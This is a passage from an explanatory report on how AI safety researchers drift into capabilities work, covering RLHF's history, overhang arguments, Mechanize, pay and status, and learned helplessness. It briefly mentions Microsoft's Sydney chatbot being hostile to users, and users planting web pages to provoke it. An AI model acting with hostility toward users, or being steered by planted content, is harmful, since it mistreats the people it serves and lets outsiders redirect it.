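Many safety researchers at labs give a more practical reason. Like Anthropic, they argue that they need to study large models and that somebody has to build them. Outsiders often can't examine these models closely, so researchers who need to do so have to work at the labs that build them.

In its first paper, which Ngo quotes, Anthropic applied this reasoning to its own work. It wrote that researchers used to have a good excuse for studying narrow or theoretical problems, because capable general-purpose AIs weren't available. Now that large language models existed, researchers no longer had that excuse, so Anthropic set out to train a general assistant that was helpful, honest and harmless. Ngo objects that Anthropic was inventing an assistant in order to have something to make safe, rather than making existing assistants safer.

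His objection shows that the premises only weakly support the conclusion. If safety researchers need strong models, that is a good reason to join a lab's safety team or to demand that labs give outsiders better access. It is a weaker reason to train a stronger model, especially for someone who thinks others will build one anyway, because that person could wait and study what the others build.

Christiano accepts part of this criticism of his work. He had meant RLHF to be a first step towards more ambitious methods, such as having AIs debate each other so that people can judge difficult questions. He expected these methods to start producing interesting results on one of OpenAI's smaller models, but they needed models about a hundred times larger. Most of the follow-up work didn't do well even on GPT-3. He says the most convincing argument against his work's value is that he could have left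 RLHF to others and spent the time on approaches that suited small models.

He still defends the work overall. He thinks that researchers struggle to make progress on hard alignment problems until they have implemented the basic solutions, and that doing so teaches them to turn theory into working systems. A researcher who waits for someone else's model may also have little time to study it before a stronger one replaces it.

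How much hope a person needs to accept this argument depends on how well lessons from one model carry over to the next. Mira could accept it, since she thinks there is a 10% chance that somebody will find a way to control AI and wants to raise that chance. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky that safety methods will stop working at some critical level of capability has much less reason to accept it, because she sees even the strongest model in a lab today as weak compared with the one she fears.

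### Insiders gain influence and skill

A worried person might also join a lab to influence its decisions, or to gain knowledge and a reputation that she can use elsewhere. Carlsmith had written about frontier AI from a distance for years, and he expects to learn a great deal at Anthropic even if he doesn't stay. This argument works only if she can change something important at the lab or leave with something valuable. She must also keep her original aims, and the good that follows must outweigh the harm from her contribution to capabilities.

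Daniel Kokotajlo's career supports this view to some extent. A commenter on Ngo's essay points out that people listen to Kokotajlo partly because he worked at OpenAI before he left and criticised it. With better foresight, he might never have joined, and then he would have had trouble getting anyone to notice him.

In early 2023, members of the commenter's own research group discussed ways of getting better results from language models, such as having them write out their thinking. They thought these ideas would speed up capabilities, so they published nothing about them and carried on with theory. The group got almost no credit for this, and had trouble keeping people and raising money.

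A new employee of a large lab, however, usually has little say in its strategy and may not see its most sensitive information. Even a senior employee may put off criticising the company to keep her influence for later. Ngo could find no public criticism of OpenAI that Christiano made while working there. Ngo thinks people took Christiano's thoughtfulness and successful predictions as evidence that OpenAI was on the right track. If so, OpenAI may have gained more from Christiano's reputation than he gained from his position there.

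Carlsmith took some precautions against this. He and Anthropic agreed that he would need its approval only for what he publishes about his work there, and that he could otherwise write freely if he made clear that he was speaking for himself. He says he would see it as a strong reason to leave if he couldn't write as he wanted. He also plans to arrange his finances so that he can comfortably afford to leave.

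Another commenter on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* asked why Carlsmith was willing to accept shares in the company. If his work showed that a model was too dangerous to train further or release, he could lose a lot of money by saying so. He had already admitted that shares might distort his judgement, but refusing them would have been a stronger precaution than the admission.

Geoffrey Irving did safety research at both OpenAI and DeepMind before moving to the UK AI Security Institute. In a statement that Ngo quotes, Irving says that technical safety work at a lab both improves safety and speeds up AI. He thinks the arguments that the benefits outweigh the harms are correct in many cases, but he found them "uneasy to live in day to day". He may have been right both to do the work and to leave, since his lab experience is presumably useful to a government body that tests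 the labs' models.

Someone who hopes to change a lab from within has to think that the lab can change. People who only want skills and a reputation don't need that belief, but they do need enough time to use them, so it makes little sense to spend three years learning if they expect superintelligence in two.

### Faster progress now makes later progress smoother

The overhang argument is the only one of the five in which speeding up AI is itself the benefit. Progress depends on several inputs, including computing power, money, better algorithms and knowledge of what models can do. If people hold one of these back while the others keep growing, they create an overhang, and AI improves very suddenly once someone takes advantage of it. Researchers and governments then have less time to react than with steady progress, so it may be safer to use up the overhang now.

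This table gives a made-up example in which AI becomes dangerous when its capability reaches 100. In two of the columns, people pause progress in years 2 and 3.

| Year | Steady progress | Hold, then full catch-up | Hold, then no catch-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 | 80 | 80 | 40 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| 6 | | | 80 |
| 7 | | | 100 |

With full catch-up, the hold gains no time and produces a 60-point jump in one year. With no catch-up, it gains two years and produces no jump. The argument works only if the real world is fairly close to full catch-up.

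Christiano estimates that faster progress later would cancel most, but not all, of the benefit of slowing AI progress now. He argues that if researchers had avoided RLHF, people would have underestimated language models for longer. Progress would have been slower for a while, then faster and more abrupt once people noticed their mistake. For the same reason, he would rather the first models able to transform the world cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because companies that start from a lower level of spending can scale up faster later. He expects most useful safety work to happen when researchers have systems that are close to being dangerous, so he values time at that stage much more than time now.

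Ngo objects that people have defended speeding up almost every input in this way. The overhang argument assumes that something else will limit progress later. But safety-minded people have argued for faster algorithms, more investment, better public understanding of AI and getting more out of existing models. Some have worked on easing visas for AI researchers, and others are considering a large European AI project. Ngo calls this a "bottleneck of the gaps", because the limiting factor is always whatever nobody in AI safety has decided to speed up yet. He thinks it is more natural to assume that work done earlier lets people do more later.

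The supply of chips was the most plausible remaining limit, and Ngo thinks it has become a weak one. AI investment accounted for 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, and an investment fund with roots in AI safety has put $400 million into removing a bottleneck in chip production. Ngo recalls Sam Altman telling him that faster progress in algorithms would reduce a possible computing overhang. Ngo later learned that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add to the spare computing power Altman had called a danger.

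The argument is also hard to test, because whatever happens, its supporters can say that going more slowly would have been worse. That doesn't make it false, and overhangs can exist. But anyone who uses it should say which input will limit progress later and why nobody will be able to speed that one up too.

The amounts of time in dispute can be small. Christiano's critic thought ChatGPT had sped up AI as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have, mostly because of RLHF. He guessed that total investment in 2023 was $200 billion to $500 billion, which would make that an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano estimated that cancelling ChatGPT's release would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. The critic thought eight to sixteen weeks was closer, and also worried that the release had drawn Microsoft and Google into a race. Christiano guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language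 models had brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

These were all rough guesses, but a few days is far more than the ten and a half minutes in Piotr's example. By the same calculation, if doom were certain, bringing it forward by three days would take a total of about 66 million years of life from eight billion people. Christiano would answer that doom isn't certain and that his work made it less likely. So he needs to believe that smoother progress raises the chance of a good outcome and that people will use the extra warning well.

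### Mechanize

In 2025 Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who had all worked at Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, founded Mechanize. The company builds simulated workplaces, tests and training data to help AI learn to do people's jobs. It aims to fully automate the economy, so its work is capabilities work. Fortune reports that Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor.

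People who think despair drives researchers into capabilities work might cite Mechanize as an example, particularly because of an essay by its founders. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that people have little control over which technologies they develop. The founders point out that inventors often make the same discovery independently, as when an American and a Frenchman found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, and that civilisations with no contact with each other developed irrigation, writing and money. They accept that people have held back nuclear power, but say it had good substitutes. They think countries can't resist a technology with large, quick and unique advantages, and that AI able to replace workers entirely is such a technology. They say the only real choice is whether to hasten it or wait for others to build it.

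A despairing person could also call full automation inevitable, but the founders say it is desirable too. They expect it to bring enormous wealth, cures that greatly extend people's lives, and perhaps an end to chronic pain, and they tell readers, "We should be glad."

Barnett explains his own reasons at greater length in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* (2026). He thinks AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction and that a delay wouldn't reduce the risk much. He expects AI to become safer the way planes, lifts and anaesthetics did, as people used them widely and fixed the problems that appeared. This is almost the opposite of Yudkowsky's view that people will get only one attempt.

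Barnett would accept a one-year delay if it lowered the chance of extinction by ten percentage points. He would reject a ten-year delay that lowered it by one point, because he thinks nearly a billion people whom faster medical progress might have saved would die in that decade. By his figures, each year of delay would lead to a little under 100 million deaths, while one percentage point of extinction risk is equivalent to 80 million deaths among the eight billion people now alive. He would therefore consider a delay worthwhile if it reduced the risk by a bit more than one point per year.

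That calculation leaves out future generations. Barnett thinks it is too hard to predict how any policy will affect them, and that AIs that replaced humanity might build a worthwhile civilisation. Many people who fear extinction would reject both claims. But someone could accept his way of counting and still want a delay, if they thought each year of delay would reduce the risk by several percentage points.

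Barnett's other writing is consistent with this. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he says that AIs with goals of their own would probably seek legal rights and trade with people instead of overthrowing governments. He wrote that post when GPT-4 was still his main evidence, so he may have held these views before he helped found the company. In another comment, he calls speeding up AI morally acceptable as long as it comes with adequate safety measures. Someone who thought safety was hopeless would have little reason to add that condition. The founders also reject the idea that they are knowingly bringing about a disaster. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) respond to critics who say their work will destroy the world, and complain that the best-known book making the case for doom lacks evidence.

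Zvi Mowshowitz criticizes Mechanize's founders in *You Better Mechanize*. He disagrees with them about how far off AGI is and how hard its problems will be, and he minds outcomes that they don't. But he concludes that founding Mechanize was an obvious thing to do for people with their beliefs.

In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, Jan Kulveit calls the essay on inevitability a clever justification for doing harm. He objects that it leaves out the possibility that humanity will become better at making deliberate choices together. Luke Drago similarly argues in *Technocalvinism* that people can speed up some technologies relative to others. The founders concede that governments can delay a technology. Delay is mainly a drawback for someone who expects AI to bring cures, but it gives someone who expects AI to kill everyone more years of life and more time to find a solution. That person could accept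 everything the founders say about inevitability and still refuse to work for them.

Mechanize is therefore poor evidence that despair leads to capabilities work. Its founders had studied trends in AI, which is different from trying to keep AI under control, and nothing in these writings suggests that they expected failure and gave up. Their private motives may differ from their published ones, and people hiring engineers have good reason to sound cheerful. But the founders' stated reasons depend on the risk being low and the benefits large, so a pessimist would have to give up their pessimism to accept those reasons.

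## How pay, status and shifting definitions draw safety researchers into capabilities work

Unlike the founders of Mechanize, who chose capabilities work openly, a safety researcher can end up doing it without deciding to, while she still hopes to succeed and still has "safety" in her job title. Richard Ngo thinks this happened at all three leading labs. He worked at DeepMind from 2018 to 2020, joined OpenAI in 2021 and has since left. In *What just happened?* (August 2026), he says alignment researchers did much of the work that produced today's chatbots.

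Ngo uses the term "pragmatic alignment" for the outlook of people who justify a project by its indirect effects on how AI turns out. These people almost never say in public that a colleague is misusing such arguments. Ngo isn't confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world, but he complains that people who set out to advance alignment faster than capabilities may have advanced capabilities faster instead, and that nobody held them to account.

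Ngo saw part of this history himself and relies on two books, conversations and inference for the rest. At least one of his inferences was wrong. He first wrote that Dario Amodei had been unwilling to hold back even OpenAI's influential paper on scaling laws. One reader replied that OpenAI had withheld the paper for about six months, and another had heard that Amodei opposed publishing it. Ngo retracted the claim and admitted that he had inferred Amodei's attitude from Amodei's role as the paper's senior author.

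### From human feedback to ChatGPT

Paul Christiano began writing about training AI on human judgements in 2015, as he recounts in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thought this was the simplest plausible way to align a system, but he expected simple versions to run into trouble because people can't easily judge the consequences of a very capable system's actions. Most researchers thought human ratings were too expensive to use, so they took no interest in what might go wrong later. Christiano hoped a working version would change their minds.

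When he joined OpenAI full time in 2017, he considered starting with ratings from an algorithm. Amodei, his manager, persuaded him to use real people. The project went surprisingly well, and *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF* credits the resulting paper with prototyping the method.

Christiano wanted to move on quickly to iterated amplification, his plan for combining many AIs that imitate people into a more capable but still safe system. He hoped to have a first version around the end of 2018, but his timetable was about two and a half times too optimistic. Geoffrey Irving, who joined in mid-2017, wanted to go beyond RLHF by having AIs debate each other. In 2018 Irving started a larger team to apply RLHF to language models, and it finished its first project in 2019. When he left for DeepMind, Christiano took over the team and improved the method until it seemed ready for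 products. Some of the team then began putting it into products, and Ryan Lowe came to lead that work as a separate group. Christiano left at the start of 2021 to return to theory.

Ngo says the engineering had little to do with the theories. He thinks someone with foresight who wanted only to make models more capable would have done much the same work. He knows of only two attempts at OpenAI at more principled research on supervising AIs that are hard to check, and neither made much progress. Christiano's dates suggest a less cynical reading, in which the first step took so long that others found a commercial use for it before he could take the second.

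Meanwhile Amodei was pushing OpenAI to build larger language models, partly on the grounds that alignment research needed them. In 2019 he told the journalist Karen Hao that he wanted a model strong enough to have a meaningful conversation about human values. Irving later recalled that his colleagues had struggled to make models follow instructions, and then decided, "let's just make the language models stronger". But Christiano, another of OpenAI's safety researchers, has told Ngo that he didn't support scaling up GPT-2.

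By 2021 John Schulman was working on WebGPT, which let a language model browse the internet. Ngo remembers him presenting it as partly an alignment project, because a model that can look things up might be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined him, including Jacob Hilton, Jeff Wu and William Saunders. Browsing proved unreliable, but the project had already produced a question-answering model trained on human feedback. Someone on the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web", and Ngo understands that ChatGPT reused much of WebGPT's code.

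A commenter who was on OpenAI's reinforcement-learning team remembers telling everyone involved at the time that the argument about honesty was obviously a poor reason to expect WebGPT to help, but the project went ahead.

### How much difference human feedback made

The strongest reply to Ngo's history is that RLHF hardly mattered to ChatGPT's success. Christiano published his retrospective on 25 January 2023, less than two months after the launch. He wrote that developers could get nearly the same results with supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate examples of good answers. In the comments he said ChatGPT had its impact mainly because OpenAI had trained it to talk to ordinary users, made it easy to try, and released it to a public that didn't know how good language models had become. He had seen only modest differences between an OpenAI model trained with RLHF and a similar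 one trained on examples.

Oliver Habryka, his critic in the comments, disagreed, saying that good examples are laborious to write and that RLHF gives developers finer control over what a chatbot will say, including the offensive remarks that had made earlier chatbots fail. An apparent test came in early 2023, when Microsoft released a chatbot in its search engine Bing that called itself Sydney and was sometimes hostile to users. A well-informed outsider guessed that Microsoft had trained Sydney on examples without RLHF. Habryka concluded that companies needed RLHF to make a chatbot they could sell.

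That guess may be right, but Sydney differed from ChatGPT in other ways too. It could search the web, for instance, and users planted pages there to provoke it.

Ngo also cites OpenAI's report that its raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a model with more of them is usually more capable.) Ngo takes the larger model to be one that had already been trained on examples, which would make this a direct comparison between RLHF and training on examples. But in the sentence he quotes, OpenAI wrote only "GPT-3". If OpenAI meant the unmodified model, the result shows the combined effect of examples and RLHF, and is much weaker evidence about RLHF alone. Beth Barnes also pointed out that OpenAI had trained the smaller model to please the same sort of raters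 who then judged it. Ngo conceded that this could greatly reduce the apparent advantage.

None of this settles how useful RLHF was, but Christiano's figures are consistent. His wild guess is that he sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, and 0.3% of four years is about four days, which matches his estimate that he brought powerful AI closer by a few days. He also guesses that he was among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI in those years, but not the top ten. Ngo trusts these guesses less because the original post didn't mention ChatGPT, although Christiano discussed it at length in the comments.

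Christiano concedes a lot when he says the best case against his group is that people who cared about safety helped to train language models at all. If he is right, some of Ngo's criticism is aimed at the wrong project, but Ngo's broader point about safety researchers and capabilities still holds.

Readers also reminded Ngo that Yudkowsky had praised a later RLHF paper in which the researchers measured how their method broke down when they pushed it too far. Ngo called this surprising and useful evidence, and it moved him slightly towards thinking that the work had been a reasonable bet at the time and looks bad only in hindsight.

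### The same pattern at DeepMind and Anthropic

DeepMind's leaders didn't expect language models to lead to AGI. According to *What just happened?*, the few people there who thought seriously about AGI believed an AI would need some kind of body, so they trained simulated characters in virtual worlds. One team was building a huge game world called Gaia, where simulated creatures would hunt and eat each other as they evolved.

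Irving changed this when he arrived from OpenAI. He knew OpenAI had unreleased models more than ten times the size of GPT-2. He couldn't tell his new colleagues this, but he told them they needed to do better. In 2020 he and Jack Rae started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. He then led the development of Sparrow, which added RLHF. DeepMind presented Sparrow as research on aligning chatbots, and Ngo says it was important for the development of Gemini, the company's main product. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, had thought RLHF was too easy to work, but afterwards he said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

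Some people at DeepMind argued that language models were a safer path to AGI than agents that learn everything by pursuing rewards. Ngo doubts that they meant it, because researchers at all three labs went on to add reinforcement learning to their language models. That inference is weak, because someone can reasonably think that adding a small amount of reinforcement learning to a model of human writing is safer than training an agent by reinforcement learning alone. Samuel Marks of Anthropic still thinks language models were the safer path. He points out that today's models mostly don't cause havoc, write out their reasoning in words people can read, and are somewhat useful on tasks that can't be scored automatically.

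In its second paper on a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, Anthropic used RLHF much as OpenAI and DeepMind had. It then replaced some of the human raters with AI ones, and used models to write tests for other models and to search those models for flaws. Ngo says the more ambitious methods that RLHF was meant to lead to were never really developed, and that Anthropic handed more and more of the checking to AIs.

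Ngo thinks the meaning of "harmless" also changed. The main examples in Anthropic's early paper involved gender bias, calling mentally ill people "crazy", and opinions on gay marriage. At OpenAI, early work of this kind began because users were getting GPT-2 to write pornography. Ngo regards much of this work as brand protection or political censorship in the name of safety. One reader wondered whether it was also a natural way to practice stopping models from explaining how to make biological weapons. Anthropic later built filters for that purpose, so some of the practice may have been useful.

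### How a job can change around a person

Suppose Lena, another invented researcher, joins a lab to find out why its models lie. She can't learn much from a model that can barely hold a conversation, so she spends her first year improving how it talks. In her second year she builds it a search tool, because models that look things up make fewer mistakes. The company turns the tool into a product, and she stays with it for a third year because millions of users will show her how it fails. She now does capabilities work, though she had a fair reason for each step and is as hopeful as when she arrived.

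Ngo blames long chains of justification like hers. Christiano's early theory addressed the alignment problem directly. He then worked on RLHF to enable more research like that, and Amodei argued for larger models partly because they would help with projects like RLHF. Each added link makes the benefit to safety less certain. If two links each have a 50% chance of holding, the benefit arrives only a quarter of the time, but the larger model is more capable as soon as the lab has trained it.

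People can tell a plausible story of this kind about almost any project, and Ngo thinks they favour the stories that come with money, prestige or access to powerful people. The overhang argument was especially convenient because it made speeding up AI look like caution.

Colleagues might have challenged these stories, but Ngo says people, himself included, flinch from criticising the powerful or even thinking cynically about them. While writing the essay, he found that he had once downvoted a post questioning the field's silence about the labs, probably because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI.

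A commenter who joined DeepMind's communications and policy staff in 2018 says the company steered researchers who were asked about extinction towards calling such talk alarmist and then discussing AI's benefits for health and the climate. The commenter says researchers could speak a little more freely only after months of lobbying inside the company. The commenter blames middle managers who didn't understand that AGI might come soon, and says that supporting safety later improved a person's standing there.

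The same events may have other explanations. One reader thinks Ngo mistakes honest disagreement for self-deception. For example, if AIs will eventually do 90% of the work on alignment, making them more capable sooner is less of a loss, and a sincere researcher might accept that loss. Another suggests that competition promotes people who seek power, so a field's leaders can do capabilities work even if most of its members haven't changed their minds. A third thinks many safety researchers like AI and are delighted by new abilities they ought to dread.

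Ngo's account is also hard to refute. A reader pointed out that Christiano and Hilton had left OpenAI for a small theoretical research group, which is odd behaviour for people who wanted status. Ngo answered that a few years at a lab bring most of the available benefits, so their leaving was only weak evidence against his account. But if the account fits both staying and leaving, neither is good evidence for it.

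### Pay and status

In the discussion below *What just happened?*, a safety researcher called John says he could very likely earn ten times his present income in a capabilities job. On a hypothetical salary of $150,000, he would be giving up about $4 million over three years. His estimate covers only his own prospects. Measuring the gap properly would require comparing advertised salaries for jobs that need similar skills and adding the value of the shares that labs give their staff.

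The pay gap probably matters most when a person decides whether to join a lab. Lena would have noticed it when she left a university or a charity, but a lab presumably pays its safety and capabilities researchers on similar scales. Once there, she may have no financial reason to change teams or to resist when her project changes.

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, notes that many prominent people who worry about extinction have made large financial sacrifices, and that some have given up fortunes for safety jobs that are merely well paid. This is a reason not to treat pay as the whole explanation, although those jobs still provide a comfortable living, and less prominent people in the field have less financial security.

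Status is harder to measure, and it depends on whose opinion a person cares about. Ngo says prestige was a large part of why he joined OpenAI. One of his readers complained that the safety community respects people who have worked at labs more than those who stayed away. As a rough check, the reader searched YouTube and found many of Ngo's talks and interviews, but only a couple of talks by Scott Garrabrant, a respected mathematician who works on agent foundations and has never worked at a lab.

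Habryka replied that in his circle a lab job badly damages a person's reputation, and that he is much more likely to invite Garrabrant to his events than a former lab employee. Another reader named several well-known figures who have never worked for a lab. So a researcher can earn respect without joining a lab, but she may have to live in the right city and know the right people.

### Whether people can go on refusing

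Jan Kulveit belongs to ACS, the Prague research group that kept its ideas for improving language models to itself. In the same discussion, he argues that most people can't keep turning down money and prestige in a healthy way. Someone who refuses them gives something up every year and gets almost no credit for it.

John replied that Kulveit had left out the obvious point that John would much rather stay alive than have a few million dollars. He thinks anyone who keeps the danger in mind will find it idiotic to speed up AI for money. He accepts that a risky trade can sometimes make sense on reflection, but suspects that people who start weighing one without alarm are looking for an excuse.

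Kulveit believes that John can do this, and says he knows perhaps tens of others who can. He thinks most people's beliefs shift until the well-paid job seems harmless or even useful, so they never consciously decide to help kill everyone for a salary. Intelligence doesn't protect them, in his view, because clever people invent better justifications. He says many of those who do hold out tend to let fear of doom overrule everything else they want, much as some people avoid sex because they fear hell. He thinks this is bad for them and for their research, and he would rather change the rewards than ask for endless sacrifice.

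Another reader found this baffling. The reader said that people can be unwilling to make sacrifices without deceiving themselves, and that being honest with themselves is surely healthier. Someone else pointed out that almost no one in the world works at an AI lab.

John explained that he doesn't weigh doom against money each time. He has trained himself to treat the pull of status as a trap, because people who follow it end up conforming and get less power than they expected. He thinks others could learn to do this, but that most have to learn it from bad experiences. A co-leader of PauseAI Germany, who had quit a job to campaign and had hardly any money, didn't feel that this was a sacrifice at all. They thought most people would need at least four years of meditation or similar practice to feel the same, and might still give up if they went without money for long enough.

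The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because John describes what he does himself, while Kulveit describes what he expects most people to do. Kulveit gives no figures for this. Ngo replies to Kulveit that a few leaders who resist would make it easier for others to resist, and that a small group can be enough.

John's best reason to refuse the money is that he thinks capabilities work will make him and the people he loves die sooner. He would lose that reason if he came to believe that his own choice had no effect on when they died. Despair could therefore make researchers easier to sway with pay and status, even when it isn't the reason they move to capabilities work.

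### Organisations that need money

People often say that safety organisations drift towards capabilities because that is what investors and customers pay for. OpenAI and Anthropic both began with talk of safety and now sell some of the most capable models in the world. MIRI moved in the opposite direction, from trying to build AI as fast as possible to working on safety.

ACS is a useful test of whether a shortage of money reliably pushes safety groups into capabilities work. It was short of money between 2023 and 2025, and it had unpublished ideas that it could have used for capabilities work. A would-be donor commenting on *What just happened?* looked up its grants and counted about $2 million over its whole history. ACS nevertheless carried on with its theory of agents made up of other agents. Its funding improved in 2026, and Kulveit says it is now growing reasonably fast.

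One small group isn't enough to refute a general claim, and ACS may have had unusually stubborn members. But its history suggests that money can also change a field when only a few organisations accept it and outgrow the rest. For example, a field might have ten safety groups with ten staff each. If nine refuse commercial work and grow by 10% a year, while the tenth accepts it and doubles in size every year, after five years the nine will have about 145 staff between them and the tenth will have 320. More than two-thirds of the field will then work for the tenth group.

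Anthropic's founders intended to train large models from the start, so the company is a less clear example of drift than it may seem. It has still changed, because it once held Claude back and now competes at the frontier. In August 2026, Ngo complained that no employee had publicly resigned over this. Benton and Coxon left within weeks, but both gave broader reasons related to the race between companies.

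### When safety work makes a better product

Some overlap between safety and capabilities may be unavoidable. In his reply to Ngo, Marks says many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults, so progress on alignment will probably help companies sell more. He therefore doesn't think it decisive that alignment research sped up capabilities. He would change his career if Ngo could show that people who made the same choices had done more harm than good, but he thinks Ngo has counted the harm and assumed there was almost no good.

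In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano compared avoiding useful safety methods in order to slow AI down with opposing a better tax system to keep people hating taxes. The tactic might work, but people would suffer under the bad system in the meantime.

*Safetywashing*, a paper by one commenter's team, tested a range of safety benchmarks and found that about half were highly correlated with general capabilities. On those benchmarks, a lab can report progress on safety just by training a more capable model. The work may still be useful, but the correlation makes it hard for Lena or her manager to tell whether she has improved safety in particular.

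Another commenter, Raemon, uses the product argument to criticize lab safety teams. Raemon argues that companies will fix the faults customers complain about whether or not worried people help. A researcher who fixes one early brings the next model forward without gaining the world any time, and she could have been studying problems that no customer has noticed. Someone replied that a fault can be obvious enough for a company to fix but not alarming enough to make the world wait for the fix, in which case the early work would have added something. How much it added depends on whether researchers who didn't care about safety would have done the same work anyway. Marks says they often would have when the work is on a lab's products.

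Marks's own experience shows how the overlap can grow. He says he publishes less than he used to, partly because some of his work is too routine to write up and some involves company secrets. Some of it also makes models more valuable, so to publish it he would have to argue with colleagues who want Anthropic to win commercially. He doesn't see helping Anthropic win as the point of his job, and he says he would generally be happy for every developer to have his results. But if rivals can't read them, Anthropic gets most of the benefit.

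Marks compared such researchers to engineers who make weapons more accurate before a great war, hoping to spare civilians but knowing that their army will also fight better. Marks offered this as a fair description of the dilemma. Ngo liked the comparison and added that the accurate weapons might attract so much new money that the war became worse.

### Telling drift from despair

If Lena and Piotr end up training the same model, a researcher can't tell them apart by their job histories, but could by learning what each of them hoped for and when. The table shows what the researcher might find in their diaries or old messages, and in those of Mira, who joined a lab because she thought it would help.

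| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Lena, who drifted | Hopeful about her own research | Still hopeful, with new reasons for what she does |
| Piotr, who despaired | Stops believing that his work matters | Says that nothing he does will change the outcome |
| Mira, who had a plan | Doubts her old research but sees a better use for herself at a lab | Can say what she expected to achieve, and whether she has |

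Researchers have to record their reasons when they decide, since people revise them afterwards. Ngo suggests that people state publicly which beliefs a decision depends on, and say so when those beliefs change or prove wrong, though he has integrity in mind more than research on careers. If Mira writes that she will leave unless she has published three useful results by 2028, her colleagues can later compare what she does with what she wrote.

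Changes in pay would also help to tell the explanations apart. If non-profit groups doubled their salaries and fewer people left for labs, while everyone's estimates of doom stayed the same, then money had been a large part of why people left. Piotr might stay for the higher salary too, so an observer would still need to know what he believed.

Christiano's case comes closest to having such a record. In 2023 he listed the views on alignment that had led him to RLHF, and said he had held them in 2015 and still held them. He also thought improved versions of RLHF had a good chance of aligning systems somewhat more capable than people. He wrote as someone who had kept his hope, but he was writing after the event and defending his own work.

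## What hopelessness does to motivation

Even if Piotr's diary showed that he stopped believing in his work in March and accepted a lab's offer in June, it couldn't show that he left because he had stopped believing. The popular claim also assumes that people generally give up when they expect to fail. Psychologists have studied this for about sixty years, mostly with problems much smaller than human extinction, and their theories differ on whether a person who expects failure will stop, switch to something else or try harder.

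### Expected success and how much it matters

According to expectancy-value theory, a person's motivation to do something equals how likely she thinks it is to succeed (the expectancy) multiplied by how much success would matter to her (the value). If either is zero, she has no motivation to do it.

In this example with made-up numbers, Ruth, who tests AI models for deception, values human survival at 1,000 points and a job at a lab, with its pay and interest, at 6. The percentages are her estimates of the chance that she will make the difference between survival and disaster.

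| | While she believes in her tests | After she stops believing in them |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | 1% × 1,000 = 10 | 0.1% × 1,000 = 1 |
| Lobbying | 0.5% × 1,000 = 5 | 0.5% × 1,000 = 5 |
| Capabilities job at a lab | 6 | 6 |

After Ruth loses hope in her tests, the lab job scores highest, but that score leaves out any harm she might do there. If she thinks there is a 0.2% chance that her capabilities work would cause a global disaster, she has to subtract 2 points from the lab job, which leaves it with 4 points to lobbying's 5. So an observer who knows only that Ruth has lost hope in testing can't predict where she will go next. This fits MIRI's history, since its leaders lost hope in their main research programme more than two years before politics looked promising enough to switch to.

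The theory can also explain why some people try harder when the odds get worse. A student who might fail an exam gains more from revising than one who is sure to pass. Similarly, Ruth can think humanity's chances are poor and still find her Saturday work worthwhile. People also have smaller goals. Piotr doesn't expect to save anyone, but he does expect to finish his papers, which may be enough to motivate him to start work by ten.

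This flexibility is also a weakness. If someone keeps working against hopeless odds, a psychologist can always say that the person must value success enormously. To test the theory properly, researchers have to measure expectancy and value before they see what people do.

### Learned helplessness, then and now

The best-known account of giving up began by accident at the University of Pennsylvania, where two students found that dogs that had received 64 inescapable shocks later failed to learn to jump a small hurdle to get away from a shock. In 1967 Martin Seligman and Steven Maier worked out why by comparing three groups of dogs. Dogs in the first group could end each shock by pressing a panel. Each dog in the second group received the same shocks as a partner in the first but couldn't control them. The third group received no shocks. Only the dogs in the second group later failed to learn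 to escape.

Seligman and Maier concluded that these dogs had learned that their actions didn't change the chance of a shock ending. The dogs then expected the same in a new place and didn't try. This is very close to despair as this report defines it, because the chance of a good outcome is the same with the animal's effort (p) as without it (q).

Seligman and Maier have since reversed this explanation. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) argues that passivity is the default response to a long run of shocks, and that an animal has to learn that it has control. In rats, shocks strongly activate serotonin-releasing cells in the brainstem, which makes the animals passive and fearful. When a rat learns that turning a wheel ends the shock, part of its prefrontal cortex detects the connection and quietens those cells.

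The protection can last. Adolescent rats that had controlled their shocks coped with inescapable ones 56 days later. In another experiment, rats competed for the one warm spot on a cold floor. Those that had controlled shocks a week earlier pushed harder and held the spot longer than other rats, including those that had never been shocked.

If people work in a similar way, it matters whether a safety researcher has ever seen her own efforts change anything. Someone who once found a dangerous fault and got a lab to fix it may keep working even after she comes to expect failure. A newcomer who has read the gloomiest essays and received three rejections from funders has had no such experience.

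Applying an experiment on rats to Piotr is a large extrapolation. The rats' passivity usually wore off within two or three days, whereas Piotr's has lasted for months. Most of the rats were male, and control didn't protect females in the same way, apparently because they learned to turn the wheel as a habit. Early experiments with people used loud noises and unsolvable anagrams, and participants didn't have the option of leaving for better-paid work. Having control also didn't lower the rats' stress hormones, so an active person may be just as distressed as a passive one.

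Newer work retains one part of the original idea. *Learned helplessness and learned controllability*, a review of the field, suggests that past failures can bias people against noticing when effort would pay off. A researcher who spent ten years on a failed method might therefore underrate a new method, or advocacy, without looking closely at either.

### What people do with frightening messages

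Health campaigners want to know whether scaring people makes them look after themselves. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* describes the extended parallel process model, a theory that a person who hears a warning judges how serious the threat is and whether she can do anything about it. The second judgement includes both whether the recommended action works and whether she is able to carry it out.

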